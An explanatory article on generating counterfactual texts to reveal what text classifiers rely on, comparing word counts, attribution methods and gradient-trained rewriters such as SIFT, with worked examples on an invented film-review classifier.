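# Generating sentences with opposite labels to reveal what a text classifier has learned

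## What a counterfactual text is and what it can show about a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative or keep advertisements off pornographic web pages. Developers build them by fitting a model to many texts that people have labelled. The classifier often works well on new texts of the same kind, but nobody wrote down the rule it uses, and in a modern neural network that rule is spread over millions of numbers. One way to study such a classifier is to change a text until the classifier gives it a different label, and then look at what had to change. The changed version is called a counterfactual text, or counterfactual.

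Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one. An edit can therefore change the probabilities a lot without changing the label. For example, a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative outputs positive whether the probability of positive is 0.95 or 0.55. The predicted label is the one the classifier gives a text, and the true label is the one a careful human reader would give it. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is the share of test texts on which the two labels agree, but it doesn't show why they agree.

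### The definition

Write f for the classifier, which stays fixed throughout, and suppose that f(x) = y for some text x. A counterfactual of x is a text x′ that lies close to x and for which f(x′) = y′, where y′ differs from y. When someone picks y′ in advance, it is the target label. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, write the search for the best counterfactual as a constrained optimisation problem:

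minimise d(x, x′) over all texts x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is a distance between texts, and there is no single right choice. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, leave the choice to the user. They try three distances: the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, relative to the length of the text; the distance between numerical encodings of the two texts, a rough measure of difference in meaning; and the difference between their syntax trees. They add two conditions. The probability of the target label must exceed a threshold, which the user can raise to exclude texts that the classifier only barely assigns to that label. And x′ must stay within the domain, so that a counterfactual of a film review is still a plausible film review. One of their examples replaces the last word of "this beautifully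 animated epic is never dull" with "entertaining".

### An invented rating classifier

The following classifier is invented and small enough to work out by hand. It scores a text by adding up a weight for each word: −1 for "dull", +1 for "fine", −2 for the rating "3/10", +2 for "8/10", and 0 for every other word. It converts the score into a probability, p(positive) = 1/(1 + e^−score), and outputs "positive" when that probability is above 0.5, which happens when the score is above 0.

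| Text | Score | p(positive) | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film 3/10 | −3 | 0.05 | negative |
| A fine film 3/10 | −1 | 0.27 | negative |
| A dull film 8/10 | +1 | 0.73 | positive |
| A fine film 8/10 | +3 | 0.95 | positive |

Replacing "dull" with "fine" in "A dull film 3/10" makes the wording positive but raises the score only to −1, so the predicted label stays negative. Replacing "3/10" with "8/10" instead raises the score to +1 and flips the label, even though the text still contains "dull". Both edits change one word, so the two new texts are equally close to the original by word count, but only "A dull film 8/10" is a counterfactual of it. Someone who had never seen the weights could conclude from these two edits that the rating outweighs the adjective in this review.

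The adjective does have an effect. A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes its prediction. Changing "dull" to "fine" raised p(positive) from 0.05 to 0.27, and in a review without a rating, "A dull film", the same edit changes the score from −1 to +1 and flips the label.

What a counterfactual can show also depends on which edits are allowed. Suppose the editor, meaning the person or system that writes the counterfactual, may only delete words. Deleting "3/10" leaves a score of −1, deleting "dull" leaves −2, and deleting both leaves 0, which is not enough for a positive label. No deletion can make this review positive, because it contains nothing positive. Deletion can make "A fine film 8/10" negative, but only if the editor removes both "fine" and "8/10". The editor then reports the pair, and a reader can't tell from this that the rating weighs twice as much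 as "fine".

Real classifiers can behave similarly. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, trained a classifier on IMDB film reviews, and it labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. One test review praised the cast's "outstanding acting abilities", called the film fun and stylized, and ended with "7/10". Their editing model changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the predicted label went from positive to negative.

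### Four outcomes of an edit

To interpret a flip in the predicted label, one also needs to know the true label of the edited text. An edit can change the predicted label, the true label, both, or neither. The table below assumes that the classifier labelled the original text correctly and, for the invented reviews, that the adjective determines the true label.

| | True label changes | True label stays |
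|---|---|---|
| Predicted label changes | Agreement with the task: "A dull film" → "A fine film" | Reliance on an artifact: "A dull film 3/10" → "A dull film 8/10" |
| Predicted label stays | Blindness to a change of meaning: "A dull film 3/10" → "A fine film 3/10" | Failed edit: "A dull film" → "A dull movie" |

When an edit flips both the true label and the predicted one, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier may have responded to only part of the edit. For example, changing "A dull film 3/10" to "A fine film 8/10" flips both labels, but changing the rating alone would also have flipped the predicted one. This is a good part of the reason for wanting small edits, since changing fewer words leaves fewer possible causes.

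When the predicted label changes and the true label does not, the classifier has responded to something that is not a reason for the label. Often this is an artifact, a feature that merely occurs with a label in the dataset. Adversarial examples are one example of this case. Ross and colleagues describe them as minimally edited inputs that lead a model to change its prediction wrongly while the true label stays the same. People write them mainly to expose errors. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that the adversarial images of computer vision research are counterfactuals under a different name. It also cautions that people can barely see the changes to those images, and that the altered images seem to fall just outside the space of real images. In text, a changed prediction on a garbled sentence may likewise have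 little to do with how the classifier treats ordinary reviews.

Researchers disagree on whether an edit counts as a counterfactual if it changes the classifier's label but not the human reader's. Wang and colleagues hold that a counterfactual should ideally change both. Ross and colleagues impose no such condition, and *CEval* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024), a benchmark for counterfactual text generation, includes adversarial attacks among the methods it compares. The wider definition is better for studying a classifier. A rule that excluded the edit from "7/10" to "4/10" because it leaves all the praise in place would discard the evidence the study was looking for.

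Researchers test for blindness differently. People edit texts so that the true label changes, without reference to any classifier, and researchers then check whether the predicted label changes to match. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected such edits from crowdworkers. According to Wang and colleagues, each text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. Part of the data concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier trained on 500,000 unedited pairs got 90.4% of the unedited test pairs right. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and to 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. In the revised-premise data, each hypothesis occurs with two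 different labels, so a classifier that uses only the hypothesis can do little better than always guessing the most common label. The accuracy figures do not distinguish pairs on which the classifier kept its old label from pairs on which it switched to a wrong third one.

Gardner and colleagues (2020) had experts make edits of this kind and published the results as contrast sets. Nguyen and colleagues gave the experts' and crowdworkers' versions of 488 IMDB reviews to a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. The experts' edits flipped the predicted label in 84% of cases and the crowdworkers' in 81%. Crowdworkers' edits to inference pairs flipped the label in 75% of cases.

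Some of those non-flips are correct. If the classifier mislabeled the original, a successful edit changes the true label to the one the classifier already gave, so the prediction should not change. But the classifiers were right on 89% of reviews and 90% of inference pairs. If those rates hold for the texts that people edited, then in at least 5% of the experts' cases, 8% of the crowdworkers' reviews and 15% of the inference pairs, the classifier labeled the original correctly and kept that label after the edit changed the meaning.

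High accuracy on a human-edited contrast set is evidence only about the features that its editors happened to change. According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), several features may together determine the true label, and workers who fall back on simple patterns tend to change only a few of them.

An edit is least informative when it fails to change the label. The classifier may have given the edited words no weight, or its score may have changed too little to cross the threshold, and the label alone does not show which.

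The table needs adjusting when the original prediction was wrong. Ross and colleagues describe a reading-comprehension question about how many times a man called Mark went up in his friend George's plane. The classifier chose "twice", but the right answer was "only once". In the story, Mark jokingly thanks George for "those two trips". When the editor rewrote the joke, the classifier switched to "only once". This edit corrected an error and identified the sentence that caused it, but the table would place it in the artifact cell because the predicted label changed while the true label did not.

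People can also disagree about the true label. A reader of "A dull film 8/10" might reasonably trust the number over the adjective, and then the flip counts as agreement with the true label. So whoever sorts edits into the four cases must first decide whether the label describes the review's wording or the reviewer's opinion of the film.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest version, introduced by Martens and Provost (2014) in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, only deletes words. They wanted to explain why a classifier had marked a web page as unfit for advertising. Their explanation is a minimal set of words, meaning that the predicted label changes only if all of them are deleted. For one page marked as adult content, the set included "welcome" and "enter" beside plainly sexual words. Martens and Provost found those two words strange until they considered that such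 sites often greet visitors on the first page and ask them to confirm that they are adults. They limited the method to explaining why a page received the label of interest. Explaining why a page did not receive it is harder, since countless combinations of absent words might have produced that label.

Wachter and colleagues gave the idea its general form, with loan decisions and European data protection law in mind. In their main example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. The applicant can use that information without knowing how the system works. They took the notion of the closest possible world from philosophy, meaning the smallest change to the facts that would have led to the other outcome. They note that such a statement describes whoever or whatever makes the decision. If someone trusts a person only because that person is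 a Capricorn, the fact that a different star sign would remove the trust is no evidence about Capricorns. In the same way, the rating edit is evidence about the classifier and not about what makes a review favourable.

The other source is work on how people explain things. Ross and colleagues draw on a tradition in philosophy and cognitive science, from Van Fraassen and Lipton to Miller, which holds that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people answer questions of the form "why p and not q?" even when q is unspoken. For example, the question of where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use has the answer "the drawer". The answer is not "on the bed" because the pillow case there is in use, and it is not "the laundry hamper" because the one there is dirty. Each explanation matches a different edit to the question: deleting "not" makes "on the bed" correct, and replacing "clean"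 with "dirty" makes the hamper correct. A classifier with two labels allows only one q for each prediction, while one with six topics allows five, and a counterfactual explains the prediction only against the target label that the editor aimed for.

### One prediction and the classifier in general

Martens and Provost distinguish explaining how a model works in general from explaining how it works on one instance. A counterfactual explains one instance. For the invented classifier, the list of weights is a complete general explanation, and "A dull film 8/10" is one consequence of it. A neural network has no such list to read, so it is tempting to mistake a striking edit for a general explanation.

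An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that a few counterfactuals can mislead. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data that tend to produce models biased against black students. They then computed the smallest change that would give each student an average predicted grade. That change included race for the black students but not for the white students, so someone who saw only the white students' counterfactuals would have seen no sign that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes an attribute is evidence that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves the attribute unchanged is not evidence that it was irrelevant. For systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistical analysis over explanations of single decisions.

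The edit from "7/10" to "4/10" shows that one prediction depended on the rating. Finding out whether the classifier relies on ratings in general requires going through many reviews and counting how many contain a rating and how often changing it flips the label.

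## What reading the data or highlighting words leaves out

Researchers would think to count how often changing a rating flips the label only if they already suspected that the classifier relies on ratings. Without a suspicion, they first have to find candidate features to test, and generating counterfactuals is a slow way to do that. The editor that Ross and colleagues built took about 15 seconds per film review. Two faster checks can also find candidates. One counts which words go with which label in the training data, and the other highlights the words of an input that contributed most to a prediction. Whether a study needs to generate text depends on what these checks miss.

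### Counting words in the training data

The usual count is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

In an invented set of 300 sentences, 100 for each of three labels, the word "sleeping" occurs in 12 sentences, 9 of them labeled "contradiction". Then p(word, label) is 9/300 = 0.03, p(word) is 12/300 = 0.04, and p(label) is 1/3. Dividing p(word, label) by p(word) × p(label) gives 2.25, so the PMI is log₂(2.25) = 1.17 bits. If the word and label were unrelated, we would expect 4 of the 12 sentences to be contradictions, and the PMI would be 0. A negative PMI means that the word and label occur together less often than chance predicts.

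Raw PMI favours rare words. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, gets log₂(3) = 1.58 bits, more than "sleeping", although a single occurrence is hardly evidence. The standard remedy is smoothing, which adds a constant to every count before PMI is calculated. With 100 added to each count, "sleeping" drops to about 0.07 bits and the one-off word to 0.01, so "sleeping" ranks higher. In a dataset of several hundred thousand sentences, a common word keeps most of its score after smoothing.

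Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used PMI with this smoothing on two natural language inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Each crowdworker saw a premise, typically a photo caption in SNLI, and wrote one hypothesis for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral.

Words with a high PMI for contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". Gururangan and colleagues traced them to shortcuts that workers take when they have to write many sentences quickly. A sleeping person isn't doing anything else, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any caption about an activity, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an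 example of a sentence entailed by "Two dogs are running through a field". Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts because they come from how people produced the data.

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure the combined effect of the artifacts. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 52% to 54%, compared with 35%. No single word explains this, since none of the five top contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions. Sentence length is also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. A ranking of words by PMI would not include length unless someone chose to count it.

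A word can also have a high PMI without being an artifact. In film reviews, "excellent" would be near the top of the list for the positive label, as it should. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about "animal", which is a good reason to label a pair as entailment when the premise mentions a dog. Someone has to read the list and decide which words shouldn't predict the label.

### A pattern in the data need not be in the classifier

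PMI depends only on the labelled texts, so it is the same for every classifier trained on them. Suppose two classifiers learn from the 300 invented sentences. One gives "sleeping" a large weight towards contradiction, while the other compares each hypothesis with its premise and gives "sleeping" no weight of its own. Both may label all nine contradictions correctly, and the PMI is 1.17 bits in either case. One reason Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) gave for generating text instead is that PMI can find words that indicate a label but cannot show whether a model has encoded them.

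Classifiers do not always rely on the patterns that go with a label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) selected ten such patterns in MultiNLI and edited them out of texts. They found that a classifier built on BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and one built on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high when that combination was present.

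Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out what classifiers had learned from the data without editing any examples. They divided each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. Such reliance would produce this gap, but the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't show which artifact a model uses.

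Counting can also miss features that a classifier uses. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and planted names occurred in only 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72. Replacing the original actor with the "positive" actor in negative test reviews reduced accuracy from 70% to 33%.

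A word count could easily miss such a name. Suppose it occurs in 72 reviews, all positive, in a dataset with equally many positive and negative reviews. Its raw PMI is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, but every word that occurs only in a single positive review gets the same score. Smoothing with 100 removes those words from the top of the ranking, but it also lowers the name's score to 0.34 bits, below the 0.45 bits of an ordinary word that occurs in 2,000 reviews, 70% of them positive.

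Similarly, in a dataset of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava report that the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. None referred to any of the eight demographic identities tracked in the dataset, yet the classifiers relied on patterns containing identity words. A longer list might have included those words, but somebody would have had to pick them out.

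### Four ways to highlight words

Highlighting starts from the trained classifier, so it avoids the main weakness of counting. An attribution is a score for how much a word in the input contributed to the prediction, and a highlight marks the words with high scores. Four families of methods for computing attributions are common.

An extractive rationale is a short subset of the input's words that is enough to produce the prediction. For the invented rating classifier and the review "A fine film 8/10", either "8/10" or "fine" would be enough. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola in which one network selects the words while another predicts the label, and training pushes the prediction from the selected words towards the prediction from the whole text. Because the two networks learn together, the rationales describe that pair rather than an existing classifier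 that has to stay unchanged.

Gradient attribution starts from the vector xᵢ, the list of numbers a neural classifier uses to represent word i. It computes the gradient of a label's score with respect to xᵢ, which indicates how fast the score would change if xᵢ changed slightly. The gradient has as many components as xᵢ, so the method then reduces it to one number per word. Common choices are the gradient's length, the average of its components, and its dot product with xᵢ, known as gradient times input.

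Gradients can be tiny even for important words when the classifier is already sure. In the invented classifier, p(positive) rises at a rate of 0.25 per point of score when the score is 0, but only 0.05 when the score is 3. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging over m steps on a straight line from a baseline text b, for example one that consists of blanks, to the actual text x:

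attribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k running from 1 to m

Here f is the score for the label and ∇ᵢ its gradient with respect to word i.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It masks or deletes random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are left. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The model's coefficients are the attributions. For the invented classifier's score on "A fine film 8/10", LIME would give "fine" a coefficient of 1 and "8/10" a coefficient of 2. In this case a highlight is more informative than a counterfactual made by deletion, which can't rank the two words.

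SHAP, from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, also compares outputs with and without particular words, but it averages over the orders in which the words could be added. For example, a classifier might give a text a 0.5 probability of being positive when it contains neither "not" nor "bad", 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad", and 0.7 with both. Adding "bad" first changes the probability by −0.4, and adding it after "not" changes it by +0.3, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.05. The same calculation gives "not" a value of +0.25. The two values add up to 0.2, the total change from 0.5 to 0.7. But −0.05 makes "bad" look almost irrelevant, even though it has a large effect whose direction depends on whether "not" is present. Long texts have too many orders to try, so implementations estimate the average.

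### Features that are not in the text

All four methods distribute credit among the words of the input. For the review "A dull film", any of them could highlight "dull", but none could highlight a rating, because the review doesn't have one. Adding "8/10" would raise the invented classifier's score from −1 to +1 and flip the label. Someone who looked only at reviews without ratings would never learn that ratings affect the label.

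Ross and colleagues also object that highlights are not contrastive, meaning they don't show what would have to be different for the classifier to output a particular other label. This objection is a little too strong for gradients, which one can compute for any label's score. Their own editor uses such gradients to choose which words to rewrite, but the gradients don't supply the new wording.

To show what insertion adds, Ross and colleagues built a classifier with a known fault. They used RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about short passages. They searched the training passages for a sentence that shared at least four consecutive words with the right answer and didn't overlap more with a wrong one. Of the 87,866 training questions, 11,188 had such a sentence. They put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence in enough of these to make up 10% of the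 training data. A classifier could now do well on those questions by choosing the answer closest to the phrase. They trained one classifier on the altered data and another on the original data, then compared the two.

Both classifiers got 84% of the test questions right, so accuracy did not reveal the fault. But when the editor rewrote passages to change the faulty classifier's answer, 17.2% of its edits contained "interesting to note that". In one passage, a father has four children who all go to the same university. The editor left that statement in place and added that it was interesting to note that three of them got good marks there. When asked how many of the children had gone to the university, the classifier then answered "three" instead of "all".

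A developer reading these edits would probably notice the same odd phrase in about one of every six. But the experiment had only one planted phrase, and Ross and colleagues don't report how often it appears in edits made for a classifier without the fault. Without that false-alarm rate, the 17.2% is hard to interpret. Their editor is normally trained on the same texts as the classifier. If it was here, a tenth of those texts contained the phrase, and some of the insertions may be imitation. In the example, the inserted sentence also contains "three of them", which might have changed the prediction of a classifier without the fault too. Deleting only the planted phrase from the edited passage and running the classifier again would have shown whether the prediction depended on it.

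Ross and colleagues argue that gradient attribution would not have revealed the fault, since the phrase was not in the original passage, though they didn't test this. Their argument holds for passages without the phrase, but the altered training data contained thousands of passages with it, and gradient attribution might well have highlighted the phrase in those.

### How well highlighting finds planted words

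In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested highlighting on texts that do contain the planted feature. They used two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, some of them toxic, and added special tokens in three ways. In the first, a single token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Counts of single words would miss this third kind, because neither token indicated a label by itself.

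For each version, Bastings and colleagues trained one classifier based on BERT and one based on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Before testing any highlights, they checked that the classifiers had learned the planted rule. On test texts whose labels followed the rule, these classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the unaltered data were right half the time, the same as guessing. They then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted tokens, using the top word for the first kind of rule and the top two for the others. The table gives the range of precision for BERT across the three datasets.

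| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of components | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, masked text as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

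The simplest method, taking the length of the gradient, did best. It found nearly every planted token with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Averaging the gradient's components instead cut precision to less than half. The ranking was different on the LSTM, where the length of the gradient had a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-token rules. Gradient times input found every planted token for the single-token rule, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule in long reviews.

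A developer who picks a method because it worked on another network can therefore be badly misled. Bastings and colleagues show an example in which four methods scored the word "eastwood" in a review for the same BERT classifier. One gave it the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one gave it a score in between.

Eshuijs and colleagues found similar results in more recent work with the planted actors. For each of 1,000 positive reviews, they compared the attribution given to the planted "negative" name with that given to a random name in the same place. LIME distinguished the two names better than integrated gradients did, and so did their own method. The method finds the parts of GPT-2 that push directly towards a label and traces their output back to the input words. It needs only one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. The test here is easier than that of Bastings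 and colleagues, because the position of the name is known and the name doesn't have to outrank the rest of the review.

Planted words are also simpler than many real artifacts. For a similar test on chat models, *XAI-Units* (2025) uses "Bumfuzzle" as its trigger because ordinary prompts almost never contain it. Real artifacts are often common words that are sometimes a good reason for the label, like "no" in a contradiction. Others, such as a hypothesis being long or repeating the premise's words, aren't tied to any particular word, so highlighting has no natural way to mark them. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

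### When the cheaper checks are enough

Counting is enough when the question is about the dataset. A team deciding whether to publish a benchmark or give its crowdworkers new instructions needs to know that a classifier can guess two thirds of the labels from the hypotheses alone. The decision doesn't depend on which later classifiers exploit this pattern.

Highlighting is enough to find candidates when the feature is a word or a short combination of words that appears in the texts at hand. The highlighting method should first be shown to find planted words in the same kind of network, which requires an extra training run. Somebody still has to change the highlighted words and check whether the prediction changes, but this rarely requires an editor. To test whether "eastwood" matters, for example, a script can replace it with other surnames.

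Generating a counterfactual can be cheaper, however, when the classifier is a large language model that its owner offers only as a paid service. The user can't compute gradients, and Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, estimate that LIME and SHAP need 100 to 1,000 calls to the model for each text. A counterfactual for a review takes three calls if the first attempt works: one to classify the review, one to generate a changed version and one to classify that version.

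Generating sentences is worth the effort if the feature may be absent from the available texts, if it is something like length that doesn't depend on any single word, or if the question is what would produce a particular other label. A developer who sees "dull" highlighted in a negative review still doesn't know whether replacing it with "fine" or "short" would change the label to positive, or whether only a rating would.

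## Training a rewriter on the classifier's own gradients

The gradient that highlights "dull" also hints at its replacement, because it indicates how the numbers representing the word would have to change to raise the score for "positive". But a small step in that direction usually leads to numbers that don't belong to any word. One way around this is to train a second network to rewrite whole sentences, using the classifier's gradients as the training signal. Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, built such a rewriter and called it SIFT, for Susceptibility Identification through Fine-Tuning. Training it to keep each sentence's label produced rewrites that suggested which parts of a sentence a classifier can do without, while training it towards a different label produced counterfactuals.

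### The method for images

SIFT adapts a method from *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (Palacio, Folz and colleagues, 2018), which applied it to image classifiers. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the compressed form.

Palacio and colleagues trained an autoencoder on about 92 million photographs from Flickr. They then passed its reconstructions to a classifier, kept the classifier fixed, and fine-tuned only the decoder to reduce the classifier's errors. The decoder's output no longer had to match the original, so anything that made no difference to the classifier could change or disappear.

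They did this for five classifiers. AlexNet correctly labelled 55.0% of the original test photographs, 51.9% of the plain copies, and 56.1% of the copies from the decoder tuned to it. Four of the five classifiers did better on their tuned copies than on the originals. But the tuned copies often looked wrong to a person. Those for AlexNet were pink, and those for both AlexNet and ResNet-50 were covered in a checkerboard pattern.

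Palacio and colleagues also gave each classifier the copies tuned to the others. ResNet-50 labelled 73.0% of VGG-16's copies correctly, but VGG-16 labelled only 7.1% of ResNet-50's correctly. They concluded that a network such as ResNet may use 10% or less of the signal in an image. But the checkerboard may simply have disrupted VGG-16's classification. A third network, Inception v3, labelled 72.5% of the same copies correctly, so they must still have contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects. Similarly, a change in one of SIFT's rewrites may help the classifier, or it may be there only because nothing in the training prevented it.

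### From photographs to sentences

For text, the procedure has four steps:

1. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reproduce sentences from a billion-word corpus and from IMDB reviews. Its encoder and decoder are both LSTMs, and the decoder outputs one word at a time.
2. They ran it on sentences from the classification task until it reproduced 99% of the words correctly.
3. They fed the decoder's output to the frozen classifier and computed a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the desired label a low probability.
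4. They propagated the gradient of this loss back through the classifier into the decoder, and updated only the decoder's weights.

The autoencoder and the classifiers start from the same vectors for the same 30,000 words, so the classifier has a vector for any word the decoder picks. A placeholder replaces every other word. The method also needs full access to the classifier's weights, so it can't be used on models offered only as a paid service.

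### Getting a gradient through the choice of a word

The fourth step has a problem that doesn't arise with images. At each position, the decoder computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 30,000 words, and then picks one word. Suppose it picks "dull". Raising the logit of "fine" slightly leaves "dull" in place, so the classifier's output doesn't change. Once the logit of "fine" is high enough, the word switches abruptly. The gradient of the classifier's output with respect to that logit is therefore zero everywhere except at the switch, where it is undefined, so the decoder can't learn from it.

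One could calculate the exact effect of each logit on the average loss by running the classifier on every possible word. That takes 30,000 runs for a single position, and each additional position multiplies the number of combinations by 30,000.

SIFT instead uses an approximation from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It first adds random noise gⱼ to the logit zⱼ of each word j. The noise is g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With noise of this form, picking the word with the highest total is the same as drawing a word according to the decoder's probabilities. The method then calculates a soft version of the choice:

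ỹⱼ = exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ) / Σᵥ exp((zᵥ + gᵥ)/τ), with v running over all words

The temperature τ controls how close the soft values are to a choice of one word. (Pfeiffer and colleagues print log z instead of z. That is correct if z is a probability, as in the formula of Jang and colleagues, but not if it is a logit.)

Suppose there are only three words, "dull", "short" and "fine", with logits (1, 0.5, 0). Adding noise of (0.1, 0.9, −0.2) gives (1.1, 1.4, −0.2). Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 gives (2.2, 2.8, −0.4), and a softmax turns these into the soft values (0.35, 0.63, 0.03). "Short" has the highest value, so the classifier receives only "short". In the backward pass, the method uses the soft values in place of that choice, because they change smoothly with the logits and so have a gradient. Jang and colleagues call this the straight-through version, because the gradient bypasses the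 choice.

To continue the example, suppose the classifier's gradient indicates that the loss would change at a rate of +1 for more "dull", 0 for more "short" and −2 for more "fine". Writing rⱼ for these rates, the gradient for each logit is

ỹⱼ (rⱼ − Σᵥ ỹᵥrᵥ) / τ

which gives +0.49 for "dull", −0.37 for "short" and −0.12 for "fine". Training moves against the gradient, so "dull" becomes less likely and the other two more likely. "Short" gains more than "fine", although "fine" would reduce the loss more, because the soft value of "fine" is only 0.03. A word that the decoder considers very unlikely hardly moves, however much it would help. The vocabulary of the rewrites therefore depends on the decoder's earlier training as well as on the classifier.

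The method is also biased, meaning that its gradients are wrong on average, because the classifier received one word but the gradient is computed as if it had received a blend of three. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to the actual choice. At 0.1, the soft values would be (0.05, 0.95, 0.00). But *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that a lower temperature reduces the bias while making the gradients vary more from one draw of noise to the next. Newer estimators have the same trade-off. Gumbel-Rao averages over several draws that lead to the same word, which reduces the variance but takes about three times as long. ReinMax, from 2023, has less bias than the simplest straight-through method but much more variance.

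Pfeiffer and colleagues found the training extremely sensitive to its settings. A temperature of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.00005 worked for most tasks, and randomly dropping words from the decoder's output made training more stable. They don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, so it is hard to know how many of the patterns in the rewrites would appear again.

### What the rewrites keep when the label stays the same

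In the first use, the decoder learns to write sentences to which the classifier gives the true label. Pfeiffer and colleagues compared three classifiers on SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences about films. A deep averaging network averages the vectors of all the words and classifies the average. A convolutional network applies filters to short stretches of text and keeps only each filter's strongest response. The third classifier is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They repeated the comparison on PubMed, a dataset of sentences from medical abstracts, each labeled as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions.

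Most of the rewrites are ungrammatical because the training doesn't reward grammar. For example, one SST-2 sentence gives a film "an 'e' for effort" and "a 'b' for boring". The rewrite for the averaging network ends in "boring boring boring boring". The rewrite for the convolutional network keeps "boring" once and fills much of the rest with "on" and "in". The rewrite for the recurrent network has several placeholders for unknown words and ends in "boring boring".

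Pfeiffer and colleagues measured such differences by counting parts of speech before and after the rewriting. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change on SST-2, followed by the change on PubMed.

| | Recurrent | Convolutional | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +63 / −1 | −3 / +3 | +93 / −9 |
| Adjectives | +25 / −12 | −1 / −23 | +66 / −1 |
| Determiners, such as "the" | −29 / +23 | +32 / −15 | −38 / +2 |
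| Prepositions | +12 / +5 | +12 / −16 | −62 / +3 |
| Punctuation | −53 / −18 | −14 / +78 | −47 / 0 |
| Unknown-word placeholder | +82 / +52 | −14 / +68 | +16 / −29 |

Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute the SST-2 pattern to how each classifier works. Repeating "boring" strengthens the signal for an averaging network, because in a ten-word sentence one "boring" makes up a tenth of the average and four make up four tenths. A convolutional network that keeps only the strongest response gains little or nothing from a second "boring", so replacing distracting words with neutral ones is enough. An LSTM can learn to ignore the placeholder, whose vector is random, so the decoder can use the placeholder to blank out words.

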